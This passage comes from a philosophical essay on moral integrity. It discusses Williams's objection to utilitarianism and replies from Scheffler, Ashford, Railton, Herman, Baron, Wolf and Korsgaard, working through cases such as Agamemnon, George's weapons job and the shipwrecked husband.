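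Marshall illustrates the difference with Agamemnon, whom Williams had discussed in a 1965 essay. The goddess Artemis will not let the Greek fleet sail for Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He is obliged as a commander to get the fleet to Troy and as a father to protect his daughter. He kills her. Williams argued that Agamemnon can bitterly regret this without thinking that he chose wrongly, because his obligation to her did not lapse when he acted against it. If the stakes were low enough, a hybrid theorist could say that Agamemnon is permitted to spare his daughter. But Agamemnon believes that he must spare her, and a permission would not capture that belief.

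A defender of Scheffler can answer that the prerogative is not meant to supply people's reasons for acting. Agamemnon's reasons for sparing Iphigenia come from being her father, and the hybrid theorist only has to remove the impartial demand that he sacrifice her. This is a good answer as long as the stakes stay within the prerogative's limit. Above that limit, the theory requires the sacrifice, and Agamemnon's obligation to his daughter counts only as a loss to him that was not large enough to permit refusal. He can still regret killing her, but the theory does not explain why he should regret it as a wrong to her rather than as a terrible loss.

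A permission therefore suits some of the commitments on Williams's list better than others. A mountaineer who lives for danger wants to be free to climb, and the prerogative gives him that freedom within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that George thinks it would be wrong for him or anyone else to take the laboratory job. He is not asking for freedom to refuse it, and telling him that he may refuse does not settle whether he is right.

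## Ashford: integrity that depends on being right

George believes that working on chemical weapons would be wrong. Williams asked what acting against that belief would do to George, but one can also ask how much the belief is worth if it is false. As Ashford argued in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000), the kind of integrity worth having depends on being right about what one owes to other people. She concluded that the present state of the world compromises people's integrity on any plausible moral theory, and that utilitarianism has the merit of making this explicit.

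### Feeling whole and being right

Ashford distinguished subjective from objective integrity. Miller quotes her definition in an encyclopedia survey, *Integrity*. A person has objective integrity only if her picture of herself is "grounded in reality", so she must not be seriously deceived about the facts or about her actual moral obligations. If she thinks of herself as decent, she must in fact lead a decent life. Subjective integrity may require only that her values be reasonable, or just that they fit with each other and with what she does.

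Suppose a man works for thirty years for a famine charity whose director is stealing the money. He acts from his deepest commitment and feels no inner conflict, but he is not feeding anyone. A plantation owner in 1800 might instead be mistaken about morality. He reads to his slaves on Sundays, thinks of himself as a just man, and never hears anyone he respects deny his right to own people. His actions fit his values, but he is not just. Both men have subjective integrity but lack objective integrity.

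Ashford argued that objective integrity is what people ultimately value and will sometimes risk their lives to preserve. She appealed to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences he liked while he floated in a tank. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want their lives to be worthwhile and not just to seem so. If the charity worker learns about the theft, he will think that he never had objective integrity, not that he lost it that day.

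Railton had similarly observed that we find it harder to identify with a commitment if we suspect that others are right to regard it as irresponsible or worthless. Knowing that it is morally defensible may deepen its value for us.

Nozick's example supports the factual half of Ashford's definition better than the moral half. A mountaineer will not settle for a simulated summit, but he can want a real one without caring what he owes to strangers. To support the moral half, Ashford also needs the premise that being decent is part of how people see themselves. Most people do see themselves as decent, and they would be shaken to learn that they were not.

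This does not yet help the utilitarian with George. If George ought to take the job, he is mistaken about his obligations and preserves only subjective integrity by refusing. But if he is right that he must not make such weapons, whatever his rival would do, then the utilitarian is asking him to give up objective integrity. We have to know what people's obligations are before we can say which theory threatens their integrity, so Ashford needs a second step.

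### A world of permanent emergencies

Nearly everyone agrees that a person must interrupt her own plans to save a life when the sacrifice is modest. Suppose a woman passes a pond on her way to work, and once a year a child falls in. Pulling the child out and going home for dry clothes takes an hour, and nobody would call it extreme for morality to require this. If a child fell in every morning, following the same rule would take her 365 hours a year. If ten fell in every day, it would take ten hours a day, and she would have to give up her job and everything else she cared about.

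Ashford argued that extreme poverty puts affluent people in something like the last situation, since there is always somebody in danger whom they could help. She held that this makes morality extremely demanding on any plausible account of our obligations, including Williams's. Williams had agreed that Jim could not decently say the captives were none of his business. Venkatesh, who is sympathetic to this part of her argument, notes that Williams suggested in 1985 that emergencies are common in the modern world.

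Cullity (2018), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes two ways a morality can be demanding. It can make requirements of us at every moment, and it can require deep sacrifices of our welfare. The rule about the pond becomes demanding in both ways as the number of children rises. Cullity also notes that philosophers first discussed the problem mainly as one for consequentialists but have come to see it as a problem for every moral outlook.

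Ashford later applied the argument to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, Ashford (2003) argued that, as things stand, contractualists' duties to people in need are not significantly lighter than a utilitarian's, even though contractualism had seemed able to remain fully impartial without making extreme demands. The duties are heavy because someone who will die without help has a much stronger objection to a principle that lets me keep my spare money than I have to one that makes me give it up.

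The fourth child in the pond is in as much danger as the first, even if a moralist who wants to protect people's projects might say that the woman has done enough after three rescues. Ashford thought that any account that recognizes these obligations will have difficulty explaining how they could avoid conflicting with people's projects. Even Scheffler's prerogative is outweighed when enough is at stake. Affluent people must therefore either give up much of what they live for or be wrong in thinking themselves decent. Ashford considered it a strength of utilitarianism that it acknowledges this conflict without claiming to resolve it.

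That is an advantage over theories that reassure comfortable people, but it is not much evidence that utilitarianism is true, because a contractualist who accepted Ashford's later article could be just as candid. Her argument from emergencies also gives no reason to give up a project for a slight gain in well-being.

### What institutions can change

If the conflict comes from the state of the world, a better world would ease it. Railton argued in 1984 that how much consequentialism disrupts a person's life depends on how bad things are, how other people act, what institutions exist and how much that person can do.

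He gave the example of a disaster that strikes one region of a country. If there is no organized relief, people all over the country may have to interrupt their lives to help. If the state runs an adequate relief system, they will usually do better to carry on as normal, because untrained volunteers are likely to duplicate one another's efforts and get in the way of skilled workers. They may even damage the economy that pays for the relief. The victims' needs are the same in both cases, but when the state provides adequate relief, a taxpayer can meet her responsibility without interrupting her life.

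Railton concluded that accepting negative responsibility would mostly mean supporting better social and political arrangements, not setting out alone to save the world. People also cannot carry out reforms unless their own lives are bearable in the meantime, so they have good reason not to give up everything that matters to them. He added that how intrusive a demand feels depends on what people expect. Few people, for example, see the taxes that pay for ambulances as an attack on their deepest projects.

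This is convincing for a country that already has a relief system. The world's poorest people have nothing comparable, and building it is as open-ended a task as rescuing them one at a time. One more campaigner may change nothing, whereas a cheque to Oxfam will help pay for a well, so for some people individual sacrifice may still do more good than politics.

Railton also objected that Williams's argument favours people who are comfortable now. Social change alienates those whose projects depended on the old order, but without it, others remain unable to live in a way that expresses who they are. When women began to demand equality, they disrupted the ground projects of many men. Ashford's distinction strengthens this objection. A husband who built his life on being a good head of the household may have been wrong about what he owed his wife. If so, the integrity he lost was only subjective.

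Ashford argued that we could in practice reach a state of the world in which utilitarian obligations would not seriously conflict with people's projects. In the 2003 article she denied that contractualists could say the same, because a central aspect of their theory would keep it exceedingly demanding in any state of the world we could realistically reach. The likely reason is that contractualists compare people's objections one at a time. As long as one person faces a grave loss that others could prevent by each accepting a smaller loss, his objection is stronger than any of theirs, however many of them there are.

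Hills (2010) answered that utilitarianism is the more demanding theory because both its act and rule versions imply extremely stringent duties to wild animals. Her reply is also a problem for Ashford's optimism. We can imagine governments ending extreme poverty, but not predation, starvation and disease in the wild. A utilitarian who counts the suffering of animals may therefore face a permanent emergency even if every human is well fed.

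One could also ask why a theory should get credit for being easy to live by in a better world. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that we should usually judge how demanding a theory is by including what it would require in other possible worlds. He thinks this makes overall demandingness very hard to assess, and that we can then no longer be confident that even commonsense morality is not too demanding. This supports Ashford's claim that the problem is not peculiar to utilitarians. It also suggests that she cannot blame the problem wholly on the state of the world, since a theory that would make severe demands in bad conditions has that feature even in good ones. Railton would probably have accepted this, because he thought morality arguably should require more of us when things are worse.

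### Replies on Williams's behalf

Alan Thomas's *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* challenges the comparison between distant poverty and an emergency. Thomas defends a virtue-ethical view on which moral judgements can be true and the reasons a good person recognizes include a reasonable partiality towards her own attachments. He argues that only a view of this kind lets people have an unalienated relation to their own character. He accepts that everyone has positive obligations to humanity in general, but denies that we can model these on the duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger, or that they make morality highly demanding.

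The pond case differs from world poverty in that the woman at the pond is the only person who can help, can see whom she must save, and is finished once the child is on the bank. But Thomas has to show that these differences make the general obligation lighter. On his view, virtues such as justice determine how much partiality is reasonable. If an affluent person benefits from institutions that keep other people poor, justice may require her to do more for them than a bystander would have to.

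Sophie Grace Chappell (not Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote about Connie and the antidote) thinks the integrity objection is best understood as relying on Williams's theory of reasons, and is therefore as questionable as that theory. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. If he is right, a utilitarian cannot simply assert that George has a reason to take the job.

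She proposes basing the complaint on autonomy instead. A morality that required people to devote their whole lives to the general good would be unreasonable because it would leave them too little say in how they live. This would allow a person to keep some of her projects without being deceived about her obligations, so it addresses Ashford directly. But poverty also leaves people very little control over their lives. An opponent will ask why one should not give up some autonomy to secure more of it for others, just as Scheffler asked why one should not commit one murder to prevent five. Chappell argues that a single strategy can deal with both Scheffler's puzzle and an objection to the autonomy proposal.

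Venkatesh does not dispute Ashford's claims about poverty, but he thinks she answers Williams only if his objection is that utilitarians ask too much. If the better world arrived, and the choir member's singing did more good than anything else she could do with her Thursdays, she could be a sincere utilitarian and go to rehearsal every week. On Venkatesh's account she would still not be committed to the choir, because she would be prepared to drop it if something else would do more good.

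George's case supports the same conclusion, since a world without poverty could still contain weapons laboratories. Jim's case is undeniably an emergency, but Marshall takes Williams to be defending the claim that a person who accepts that shooting would be best may still rationally have misgivings about doing it himself. Ashford's argument can show that Jim has to act, but it does not explain those misgivings.

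### Integrity as a matter of good reasons

Scherkoske argues in *Integrity and the Virtues of Reason* that integrity requires people to keep to their convictions to the extent that those convictions are justifiable and likely to be correct. He objects to the common view that integrity means standing by one's convictions whatever happens, because it makes a person of integrity hard to tell from a fanatic, or from someone who is closed-minded or stuck in his ways. He regards integrity as an epistemic virtue, one that concerns what we know and have reason to believe.

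Scherkoske's view is close to Ashford's, but the two differ when someone reasons well and gets things wrong. A conscientious doctor may treat her patients by the best evidence of her day and refuse to be bullied out of it, though later research shows that the treatment was harmful. She has integrity in Scherkoske's sense, but by Ashford's standard her picture of herself as someone who heals people was false. Conversely, Scherkoske's condition excludes, and Ashford's does not, a man who is right about all his obligations because he learned them from wise parents but who refuses to listen to any objection.

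Scherkoske (2012) argues in *Integrity and Impartial Morality* that integrity and impartiality are less opposed than philosophers have supposed. He thinks Kantians have already answered Williams forcefully and moved on, and that consequentialists can safely do the same. His account of integrity makes this easier to believe. If George's integrity depends on the quality of his reasons, someone can point out that his refusal will speed up the research without attacking his integrity. George shows integrity by considering the argument, and if it convinces him, he can take the job without betraying himself.

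Scherkoske's account runs into difficulty if George considers the argument carefully and remains unconvinced. He then has reason to think his conviction justified, and the utilitarian still holds that he ought to act against it. The account lets her argue with him, but it does not show how he could comply without harm if she fails to persuade him. It also suits convictions that can be correct, such as opposition to chemical warfare, better than it suits personal attachments. A man's devotion to his wife can be unwise or misplaced, but calling it "likely to be correct" sounds odd, and he would hardly be showing integrity if he loved her only as far as the evidence allowed.

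### Sincere people with false values

Scheffler left open whether his contented torturer has integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on integrity traces the difficulty to two ordinary intuitions: that integrity is primarily a formal relation a person has to himself, or between parts of himself, and that it has an important connection with acting morally. The torturer has this formal relation but does not act morally.

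Taylor and Gaita observe in *Integrity* that we may dislike a man's principles and still admire him for having the courage of his convictions. That seems right about a politician who resigns over a policy we support. It is much harder to say about a devoted Nazi, though he too may risk everything for his beliefs. Miller reports that several philosophers reject purely formal accounts of integrity for this reason, while some defenders of such accounts concede that integrity may then not be a virtue.

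Lynne McFall took a middle position, on which we need not approve of a person's principles to grant her integrity, but they must be principles that a reasonable person could think very important. People on both sides of the death penalty debate can meet this condition, but the torturer can't. Damian Cox and his co-authors objected to anything stricter. They argued that someone may strongly disagree with the Pope about the role of women in the Church and still call him a man of integrity, because we often use the word to soften a moral criticism. Ashford can reply that this person is praising the Pope's subjective integrity.

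However, a mercenary who fights for whoever pays him, knows that this is wrong, and does not care seems to meet Ashford's condition for integrity more easily than a kindly but complacent rich woman does. He is not deceived about his obligations and does not think of himself as decent, so nothing in his picture of himself is false. Miller's stronger condition requires that a person's commitments themselves be morally correct. That excludes the mercenary, but it also makes integrity harder to distinguish from simply being good.

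Williams could allow that the torturer and the mercenary both have integrity, because he did not use the word as praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Williams says that he was deeply impressed by the importance of subjective integrity, or authenticity. But if the torturer has integrity, Williams would have to accept that ordering him to stop is a justified attack on it. Ashford is right at least that a demand is not objectionable merely because it would damage someone's integrity.

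Ashford's distinction misses a difference between the torturer and George. The torturer's values are wrong, and anyone who tells him to give them up can explain why. The utilitarian shares George's hatred of chemical weapons, but tells him to act against it because of what his rival would do.

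## Herman and Baron: duty as a limit on action

A Kantian can hate chemical weapons as much as George does and not tell him to help make them, because she does not think that an act is right if and only if it has the best outcome. But she expects George to put duty before everything else he cares about, and Williams thought this was enough to estrange people from those they love. The American philosophers Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron replied that a person can put duty first and still act out of love. On their account, duty mostly stays in the background and limits what she is willing to do.

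### What Kant asks of people

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) traced all moral duties to a single principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways. In one version, people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. His plan works only because most people don't do the same. If everyone short of money did, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get the loan.

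Another version tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Fix, in *The Moral in Intimacy*, takes this to mean that people must let one another decide how to live, including whether and how to deal with each other. The borrower fails this test too, because the lender agreed to a loan, not a gift.

*Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* sets out Herman's argument that refusing ever to help others is wrong for a different reason. A world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but no human being can consistently will it, because people can't carry out their own plans unless others sometimes meet their needs. Kant classed the duty to help as an imperfect duty, which gives people an aim, the happiness of others, but leaves them some choice about when, how and whom to help. Perfect duties, such as the duty not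 to make false promises, forbid a kind of act outright.

Kant also held that an act has moral worth, and so deserves moral esteem, only if the person does it from duty. He called it amiable to help others out of natural sympathy but denied that such help has moral worth, a view many readers have found chilling.

### The man who can save only one

In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), the American legal philosopher Charles Fried took Kantian morality to forbid preferring anyone's interests merely because of who that person is. He considered a man who can save either his wife or someone else in equal danger, at no risk to himself. Fried thought it absurd to insist that the man treat the two equally, perhaps by flipping a coin. He suggested that unless the man held an office such as ship's captain, the accident was random enough to satisfy fairness.

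Smyth's *Integration and Authority* (2018) retells the story from the wife's point of view. She is treading water, confident of rescue, when she remembers that her husband was reading Kantian moral philosophy at breakfast and then sees him take out a coin.

Williams was less interested in Fried's answer than in Fried's belief that there was a question to answer. He thought that the man's reason, that she is his wife, should be enough. The further thought that he is permitted to save her is "one thought too many", and his wife might have hoped he would act without it.

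The philosopher Callcut reads Williams as mainly concerned with a conflict between the ideals of love and those of morality, though Williams also wondered whether a loving husband could bring himself to consider the stranger at all. On this reading, the passage is easily mistaken for a complaint about what a man thinks while a ship sinks.

### Duty in the background

Herman answered Williams in "Integrity and Impartiality" (1983), where she distinguished primary from secondary motives. A primary motive moves someone to act, while a secondary motive only limits what she will do when something else moves her. In Herman's example of economy, a thrifty woman buys a coat because she is cold, but her thrift keeps her from considering the expensive ones.

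Duty usually works the same way, as what Herman called a limiting condition. The husband dives in because he loves his wife. He is committed to duty in that he would not have dived in if it had been wrong.

Herman had shown in a 1981 essay why a kind person needs such a limit. Late one night, you see someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum. If you are sympathetic, you will want to help, but you can't tell from sympathy alone that you may be helping a thief.

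The limit leaves plenty of room for friendship. The duty to help people covers my friends, but I usually want to help them anyway, and they would rather I did it out of affection. I can act from affection and still have a good will, as long as I remain ready to stop if duty forbids what I'm doing. Herman thought that moral people recognize when moral reasons "are not the appropriate reasons to act on".

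She did not accept that "she is my wife" or "he is my friend" is always a sufficient reason. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, illustrates the point with Beth, who is about to help her friend John move house. If a disaster has just struck and the relief workers need Beth's medical skills, she should help them before she helps John.

Baron argued that Fried misjudged what Kant's test requires. Everyone could act on the principle of giving special care to loved ones in dire situations, so the husband may save his wife without flipping a coin. Only a far more extreme principle, such as devoting every hour to one's family, might fail the test. But Baron did not claim that the husband must save his wife. As Smyth points out, a husband who flips a coin is distasteful but violates no strict duty.

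Baron also defended acting from duty against Michael Stocker, who had imagined a friend, Smith, visiting you in hospital. When you thank him warmly, Smith protests that he is only doing his duty, and you realize that he did not come because of you. In a 1984 article, Baron replied that the sense of duty can either move a person to act, as when something is hard to do and takes moral effort, or regulate her conduct while something else moves her. So Smith could visit because he likes you, and need his sense of duty to move him only when he is tired and would rather go home.

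Baron thought we should want our friends to have this second kind of concern, because attachments create what she called moral blind spots. A headteacher who loves her nephew may honestly believe that he deserves the last place at her school. Baron wanted people to filter their feelings before acting on them. She also cared more about the quality of a person's conduct over time than about the moral worth of single acts.

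Isserow argues that the filter does not fully answer Williams's complaint. If Beth helps John only when she judges that she may, she has still consulted her conscience first, and John might have hoped that she would simply come. Isserow contrasts the filter with a bodyguard, who sleeps until something looks wrong. The consequentialist philosopher Philip Pettit describes a person whose conscience works like the bodyguard. She helps a friend move apartments without a second thought, but stops to think if he asks for help moving a body.

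The idea that duty intervenes only when something seems wrong suits the shipwreck case well. The husband does not have to judge that he may save his wife, because nothing about saving her suggests that he may not. The idea is less useful for the headteacher, who notices nothing wrong when she reads her nephew's application. A Kantian therefore probably also needs duty to make people check whether an act is permissible when nothing seems wrong.

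Isserow's main objection is to making a background sense of duty necessary for moral worth. She thinks that parents who make great sacrifices for their children deserve moral credit even if they would have made them had it been wrong, and that a kind young child deserves some too. This objection does not affect the reply to Williams, which requires only that duty and love can coexist. Herman in any case reserved moral worth for acts done primarily from duty, so she had to deny it to the loving husband.

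### How much room duties of aid leave

Duty can stay in the background only if it doesn't constantly interfere with a person's commitments. Perfect duties rarely interfere with a marriage or a choir, but the duty to help others could do so every day because so many people need help. Kantians disagree about how much choice this duty leaves. Wilson (2017) sets out the dispute in *Balancing commitments*.

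Thomas Hill holds that the duty to help others allows exceptions. The choir member must treat other people's needs as a serious moral consideration throughout her life, but she may sometimes pass up a chance to help merely because she would rather sing. Jens Timmermann and Herman disagree. They hold that the duty is loose only in that it doesn't specify particular acts, so if the choir member goes to rehearsal instead of helping, she needs some other moral ground for doing so. Kant supplied one when he wrote that people have an indirect duty to look after their own happiness, because poverty and pain tempt them to neglect their duties.

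Herman developed this into a broad defence of ordinary life. She argued that people become moral agents partly by working out what they want and learning from the results, and that they need to be reasonably content to do it. If someone needs an education to act effectively, the money for it is not available to give away. Herman thought that distant strangers' own governments have the first responsibility for their basic needs. When those governments fail, others inherit a duty to help, but it has to fit around their duties to themselves and to people nearby. She concluded that people may put their own concerns, and those of the people they love, ahead of even the dire needs of strangers, without weighing one against the other.

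Wilson's objection to this seems right. Strangers also need an education to act effectively, so the argument supports their claim as much as mine. He also imagines a case where you promise to support someone and fail to do so, and the task falls to me. This new duty does not obviously rank behind my existing plans. The two sets of needs have to fit together somehow, but Herman has not shown that the stranger's must give way.

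Wilson himself suggests ranking needs by their importance to moral agency. He takes from Kant a distinction between moral health, the basic ability to govern one's own conduct, and moral prosperity, the fuller development of one's powers. On this ranking, a woman who relies on her choir to keep functioning after a bereavement has a stronger claim to spend Thursdays there than one who merely enjoys singing, and a stranger's hunger normally outranks both my piano lessons and her singing. The ranking is more definite than Herman's account, but it leaves affluent people in much the position that Ashford described.

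A Kantian still has two advantages over the theories consequentialists have proposed. The choir member does not have to compare each evening with the best possible use of it. A Kantian who lets people favour themselves, as Hill does, also has a strict duty against killing for gain, which rules out killing a rich uncle for his money.

### The difference from Railton

Like Railton's Juan, Herman's husband acts out of love but would act differently if he thought morality required it. But Railton's counterfactual condition applies to a whole way of life, whereas the limiting condition applies to each act. Juan can therefore make his extra trip to see Linda while knowing it is wrong, because he still has the character he ought to have, but Herman's husband would have to stay at home.

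A Kantian, however, will seldom think the trip is wrong. On Hill's account, Juan may go because he wants to, as long as he takes other people's needs seriously in general. Herman would let him go because Linda is unhappy and he is her husband. Kantian duty restricts Juan less than consequentialism does, but its restrictions apply on the day of the trip itself.

Railton separated what makes an act right from how people should decide, and Fix explains why Kantians cannot do the same. Kantians think a rational person acts on what she takes to justify her act, so she would not be acting rationally if one consideration justified the act and she acted on a quite different one. For the same reason, a Kantian cannot say that people might do best to forget the correct moral theory.

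In the earlier article *Moral Deliberation and Desire Development* (2009), Wilson argues that the Kantian version is also more stable. If Juan knows that he is trying to lead the life with the best outcomes, he should keep trying to become the kind of man who can send the cheque, since his character is not fixed. Over time, this would threaten his love for Linda again. A Kantian is not trying to maximize anything, so she has no standing reason to remake herself in this way. Railton could reply that becoming detached would do more harm than good, but then Juan's love would be secure only if that were true, while the Kantian's security does not depend on comparing outcomes.

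### More than toleration

If Herman and Baron are right, a Kantian may act out of love. Herman later decided that this permission was too little. In a chapter of *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, which Wilson's 2009 article examines, she wrote that "toleration is not enough" and accepted that critics want morality to recognize the value of attachments.

Herman considered two ways of offering more. One is to argue that people need close relationships for their mental health, and that without it they could not act morally at all. She thought this would not and should not satisfy the critics, since it makes a marriage valuable because it keeps people able to act morally. The other is to hold that love has a value of its own, independent of duty. But a Kantian who sometimes let this value prevail over duty would have given up the priority of duty.

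Herman rejected the assumption, shared by both replies, that love and duty are separate things that have to be reconciled. She also rejected the picture of a person's concerns as weights on a scale, with duty always the heaviest. In her view, concerns shape one another as a person forms an idea of the life she wants. For example, a man who loves his wife and would like a better job does not keep comparing her with offers that involve constant travel, because he wants the kind of advancement that would let him live with her.

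Herman argued that moral concern shapes love from childhood, mostly without conscious thought. A baby's hunger is mere agitation, but over the years it becomes a desire for particular foods, influenced by health, manners and perhaps religion. Likewise, a child's attachments develop alongside her ability to reason and to see that other people matter. On Herman's view, what a father wants for his son already excludes bribing the football coach. He does not start with a wish to advance his son at any cost and then hold it in check with a moral rule.

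Herman (2018), in *Other to Self*, supports this with attachment theory, a branch of psychoanalytic theory. She argues that people start out attached to others, not as egoists who need morality to connect them. Mature love, on her account, is an ability that emerges later and depends on parts of a moral personality that develop along with it.

Fix similarly says that duty does not restrain a good person's other motives "as a parent restrains a stroppy toddler". If I loved someone without respecting her as a separate person with an equal say in what we do together, I would be ready either to dominate her or to submit to her. So respect is part of loving her properly. This argument is persuasive about husbands and wives, but in the shipwreck a stranger's claims compete with love. Fix suspects that someone who fails to respect strangers also has a compromised relationship with those dear to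 him, but leaves that argument for another occasion.

Wilson thinks Herman's account of how desires develop is attractive but does not answer the critics, because it explains how moral principles become part of love but not which principles these are or how much love they allow. If the duty to help others is as open-ended as Susan Wolf argued in 1982, the feelings that develop under it might leave a father very little partiality towards his son. Kantians also expect people to examine the desires they have grown up with. The feelings of the plantation owner who read to his slaves on Sundays had developed together with his moral ideas, and he should have questioned both.

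Wilson concludes that Kantians need the mental health argument after all, and that Herman was wrong to be embarrassed by it. The argument starts from how deeply people love particular others, and it gives a moral reason to protect that love. It doesn't imply that people have children in order to stay morally fit. A father can tell his son that he does things for him because he loves him. If the son asks why his father may put him ahead of strangers, the father can explain what such relationships mean in a human life. Herman made much the same point about happiness in 2002, when she wrote that "the instrumental role of enjoyment does not make enjoyment instrumental".

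Williams's view of ground projects supports Wilson here. If losing such a project can destroy a person's interest in living, a Kantian has a strong reason to protect it. But this reason is based on the damage that losing it would do to her as an agent, and Williams objected to something similar when utilitarians offered to count Jim's distress.

### After the rescue

Smyth grants that the husband need not think about permissibility while he is in the water, but asks what he will think once his wife is safe at home and he considers why he was right to save her.

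Smyth compares morality with tennis. A good player comes to the net without thinking through the theory behind the move, and nobody concludes that the theory has no authority over her game. The theory justifies the move as a way to win, which is also her aim while she plays. Smyth calls a theory integrated when the aims it uses to justify an action include at least one of the main aims people have while doing it.

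Smyth argues that Kantian ethics fails this test. Since the husband would violate no strict duty by flipping a coin, the positive value of saving his wife must come from an indirect duty to maintain loving relationships. Robert Louden, whom Smyth discusses along with Herman and Baron, defends such a duty on the ground that people without personal attachments are more likely to fail morally. On this theory, the husband's love matters because it helps him to avoid lying, stealing and killing. But he dived in for his wife's sake, so when he thinks about it afterwards, he has two different accounts of why the rescue mattered and no reason to prefer the theory's. Smyth thinks that Kantians cannot ignore this conflict, because they hold that morality's authority comes from each person's own reason. He adds that W. D. Ross avoids the problem by treating a husband's duty to his wife as basic.

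The weak point is the claim that only an indirect duty could give the rescue any positive moral value. The duty to help people in need is direct, and the husband fulfils it by pulling a drowning woman out of the water. He is surely moved in part by the fact that she is a person who will die without his help. The duty leaves him to choose whom to save, and love explains why he swims to her and not to the stranger. Smyth considers Kantians who would merely permit the husband's preference and give it no moral value. He thinks this is their most promising course, but objects that they would then have no moral account of love. Herman's later work attempts to give one, whereas Smyth's criticism addresses her earlier account.

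### Love that might not stop

Susan Wolf returned to the shipwreck in 2012 and argued that Herman's kind of reply misses Williams's point. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Luck, Value, and Commitment*, the book that contains her chapter, she thought it was not enough to move the thought about permissibility from the moment of action to a calmer time. On her reading, Williams was asking whether people should be unconditionally committed to staying within the limits of morality. Wolf thought that a commitment to one's family can be just as categorical, and that it may sustain one's desire to live. She defended a willingness, in some unspecified range of circumstances, to risk offending against the impartial point of view.

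This challenges the limiting condition itself. Kant held that a shipwrecked man who pushes another man off a plank to save his own life does wrong, even though no threat of punishment could have deterred him. Suppose the husband can save his wife only by pushing the stranger off such a plank. Herman's husband will let her drown, while Wolf's husband has not promised in advance to do so.

Wolf's reading fits Williams's doubts about putting morality ahead of a ground project. The reviewer objects that her position is unstable, because she keeps the traditional picture of morality as impartial and denies only that it always comes first. Someone who doubts morality's authority might also doubt that it is impartial, or that moral reasons differ sharply from others. But the position is at least consistent, since a person can believe an act is morally wrong and still think she has better reason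 to do it.

Wolf's view is harder to judge because she leaves open the range of circumstances it covers. It seems humane if a man lies to get his dying wife to the front of a hospital queue, but much less so if he drowns a stranger to save her. Kant would have rejected both acts, since he allowed no exceptions even to the duty not to lie.

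## Korsgaard: integrity as what makes someone an agent

Herman, Baron and Wolf all treat integrity and morality as separate things that may or may not fit together in one life. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that the two have a single source. On her view, people need integrity to act at all, and they can have it only if they value humanity in themselves and in others. She developed the argument further in *Self-Constitution* (2009). If she is right, morality as such cannot undermine anyone's integrity, because no one can have integrity without it.

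### Why acting takes a principle

A person can notice that she wants something and ask whether that is a reason to take it, whereas a dog that wants meat goes for it. Suppose a teacher is marking an essay by a student who annoys her, and she feels like failing him. Once she questions the urge, she has to decide what counts as a reason for a mark before she can give one.

She may also be torn between two marks, but she can hand in only one. In an earlier article, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard started from Hume's idea that a person is a bundle of dispositions, activities and experiences, and asked what makes the bundle one person. She answered on practical grounds that someone with conflicting desires still does one thing rather than another, so she has to think of herself as a single agent who settles the conflict. This describes how choosing looks to the person choosing,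 and does not prove that there is a separate self behind her desires.

If the teacher's irritation just happened to be stronger than her sense of fairness, it would have caused the low mark without her deciding on it. Korsgaard concluded that a person acts only when she chooses by a principle she regards as her own, such as giving each essay the mark it deserves. Someone who reflects and still always does what she feels like must be treating her feelings as sufficient reasons, which is also a principle. In the later book, Korsgaard argued that nobody can unify herself by that principle, because a person who sides with each impulse as it comes is no longer distinct from her impulses.

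Kant thought that a free person must act on a law she gives herself, and that this law is the categorical imperative. Korsgaard agreed, but thought the argument did not yet lead to morality, because it shows only that a person has to act on some law. An egoist can adopt a law that covers only his own interests over his whole life.

*Self-Constitution* reaches the same conclusion through the idea of a function. A house is for shelter, so a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and a builder who asks why it should keep the rain out has not understood what he is building. Korsgaard proposed that the function of an action is to make the person who does it into a unified agent. She called this self-constitution, and argued that only morally good actions do it properly. She answered the objection that someone must already exist in order to make herself by comparing agents to living things,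 which are always making themselves into what they are. An animal keeps itself in existence by eating, and this doesn't require a separate animal to do the eating.

### Practical identity

A principle needs content, and people get most of it from what Korsgaard called their practical identities. A practical identity is "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living, such as being a mother, a Catholic, a nurse or somebody's friend. Most people have a jumble of them, and each gives its holder reasons to do some things and forbids others. We say that a psychiatrist doesn't violate her patients' confidence, without needing to add that she ought not to, because keeping it is part of being a psychiatrist.

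We don't choose all of these identities, such as being our parents' child or a native of our country. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (Cummiskey, 2011) reports that Korsgaard accepts this and holds that an unchosen identity binds us when we endorse it and reaffirm it in what we do. A woman who has cut herself off from a cruel father need not have a daughter's obligations to him, though she is still his daughter.

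This explains why a deep commitment is so firm. Korsgaard noted that "integrity" originally meant oneness, and that we also use it of people who live up to their own standards. She thought the two meanings belong together because living up to their standards is what unifies people. If an action would destroy the description under which someone finds her life worth living, she would be for practical purposes "dead or worse than dead", and her obligation not to do it is unconditional. Williams also thought that such commitments partly define a person, but he treated them as things she cares about, and she may act against one and survive as a damaged agent. For Korsgaard, they are among the things that enable her to act for reasons at all.

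Korsgaard also wrote that every obligation is a reaction against a threatened loss of identity. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose commentary is printed in the 1996 book, called this a "huge exaggeration" in a passage that Matthew Wang Downing quotes on his blog. Cohen said that if he gave nothing to the distant dying who troubled his conscience, he would still be himself. He might even think gloomily that such selfishness was typical of him, and lose his grip on himself only if he suddenly became very generous. Cohen seems right about single lapses, and Korsgaard allowed that a person can betray an identity once and know that she will survive it. Korsgaard needs the weaker claim that someone who failed in all her roles all the time would no longer have reasons to do anything in particular. That claim is more believable, but it does little to keep the teacher from failing one annoying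 student.

### From any identity to morality

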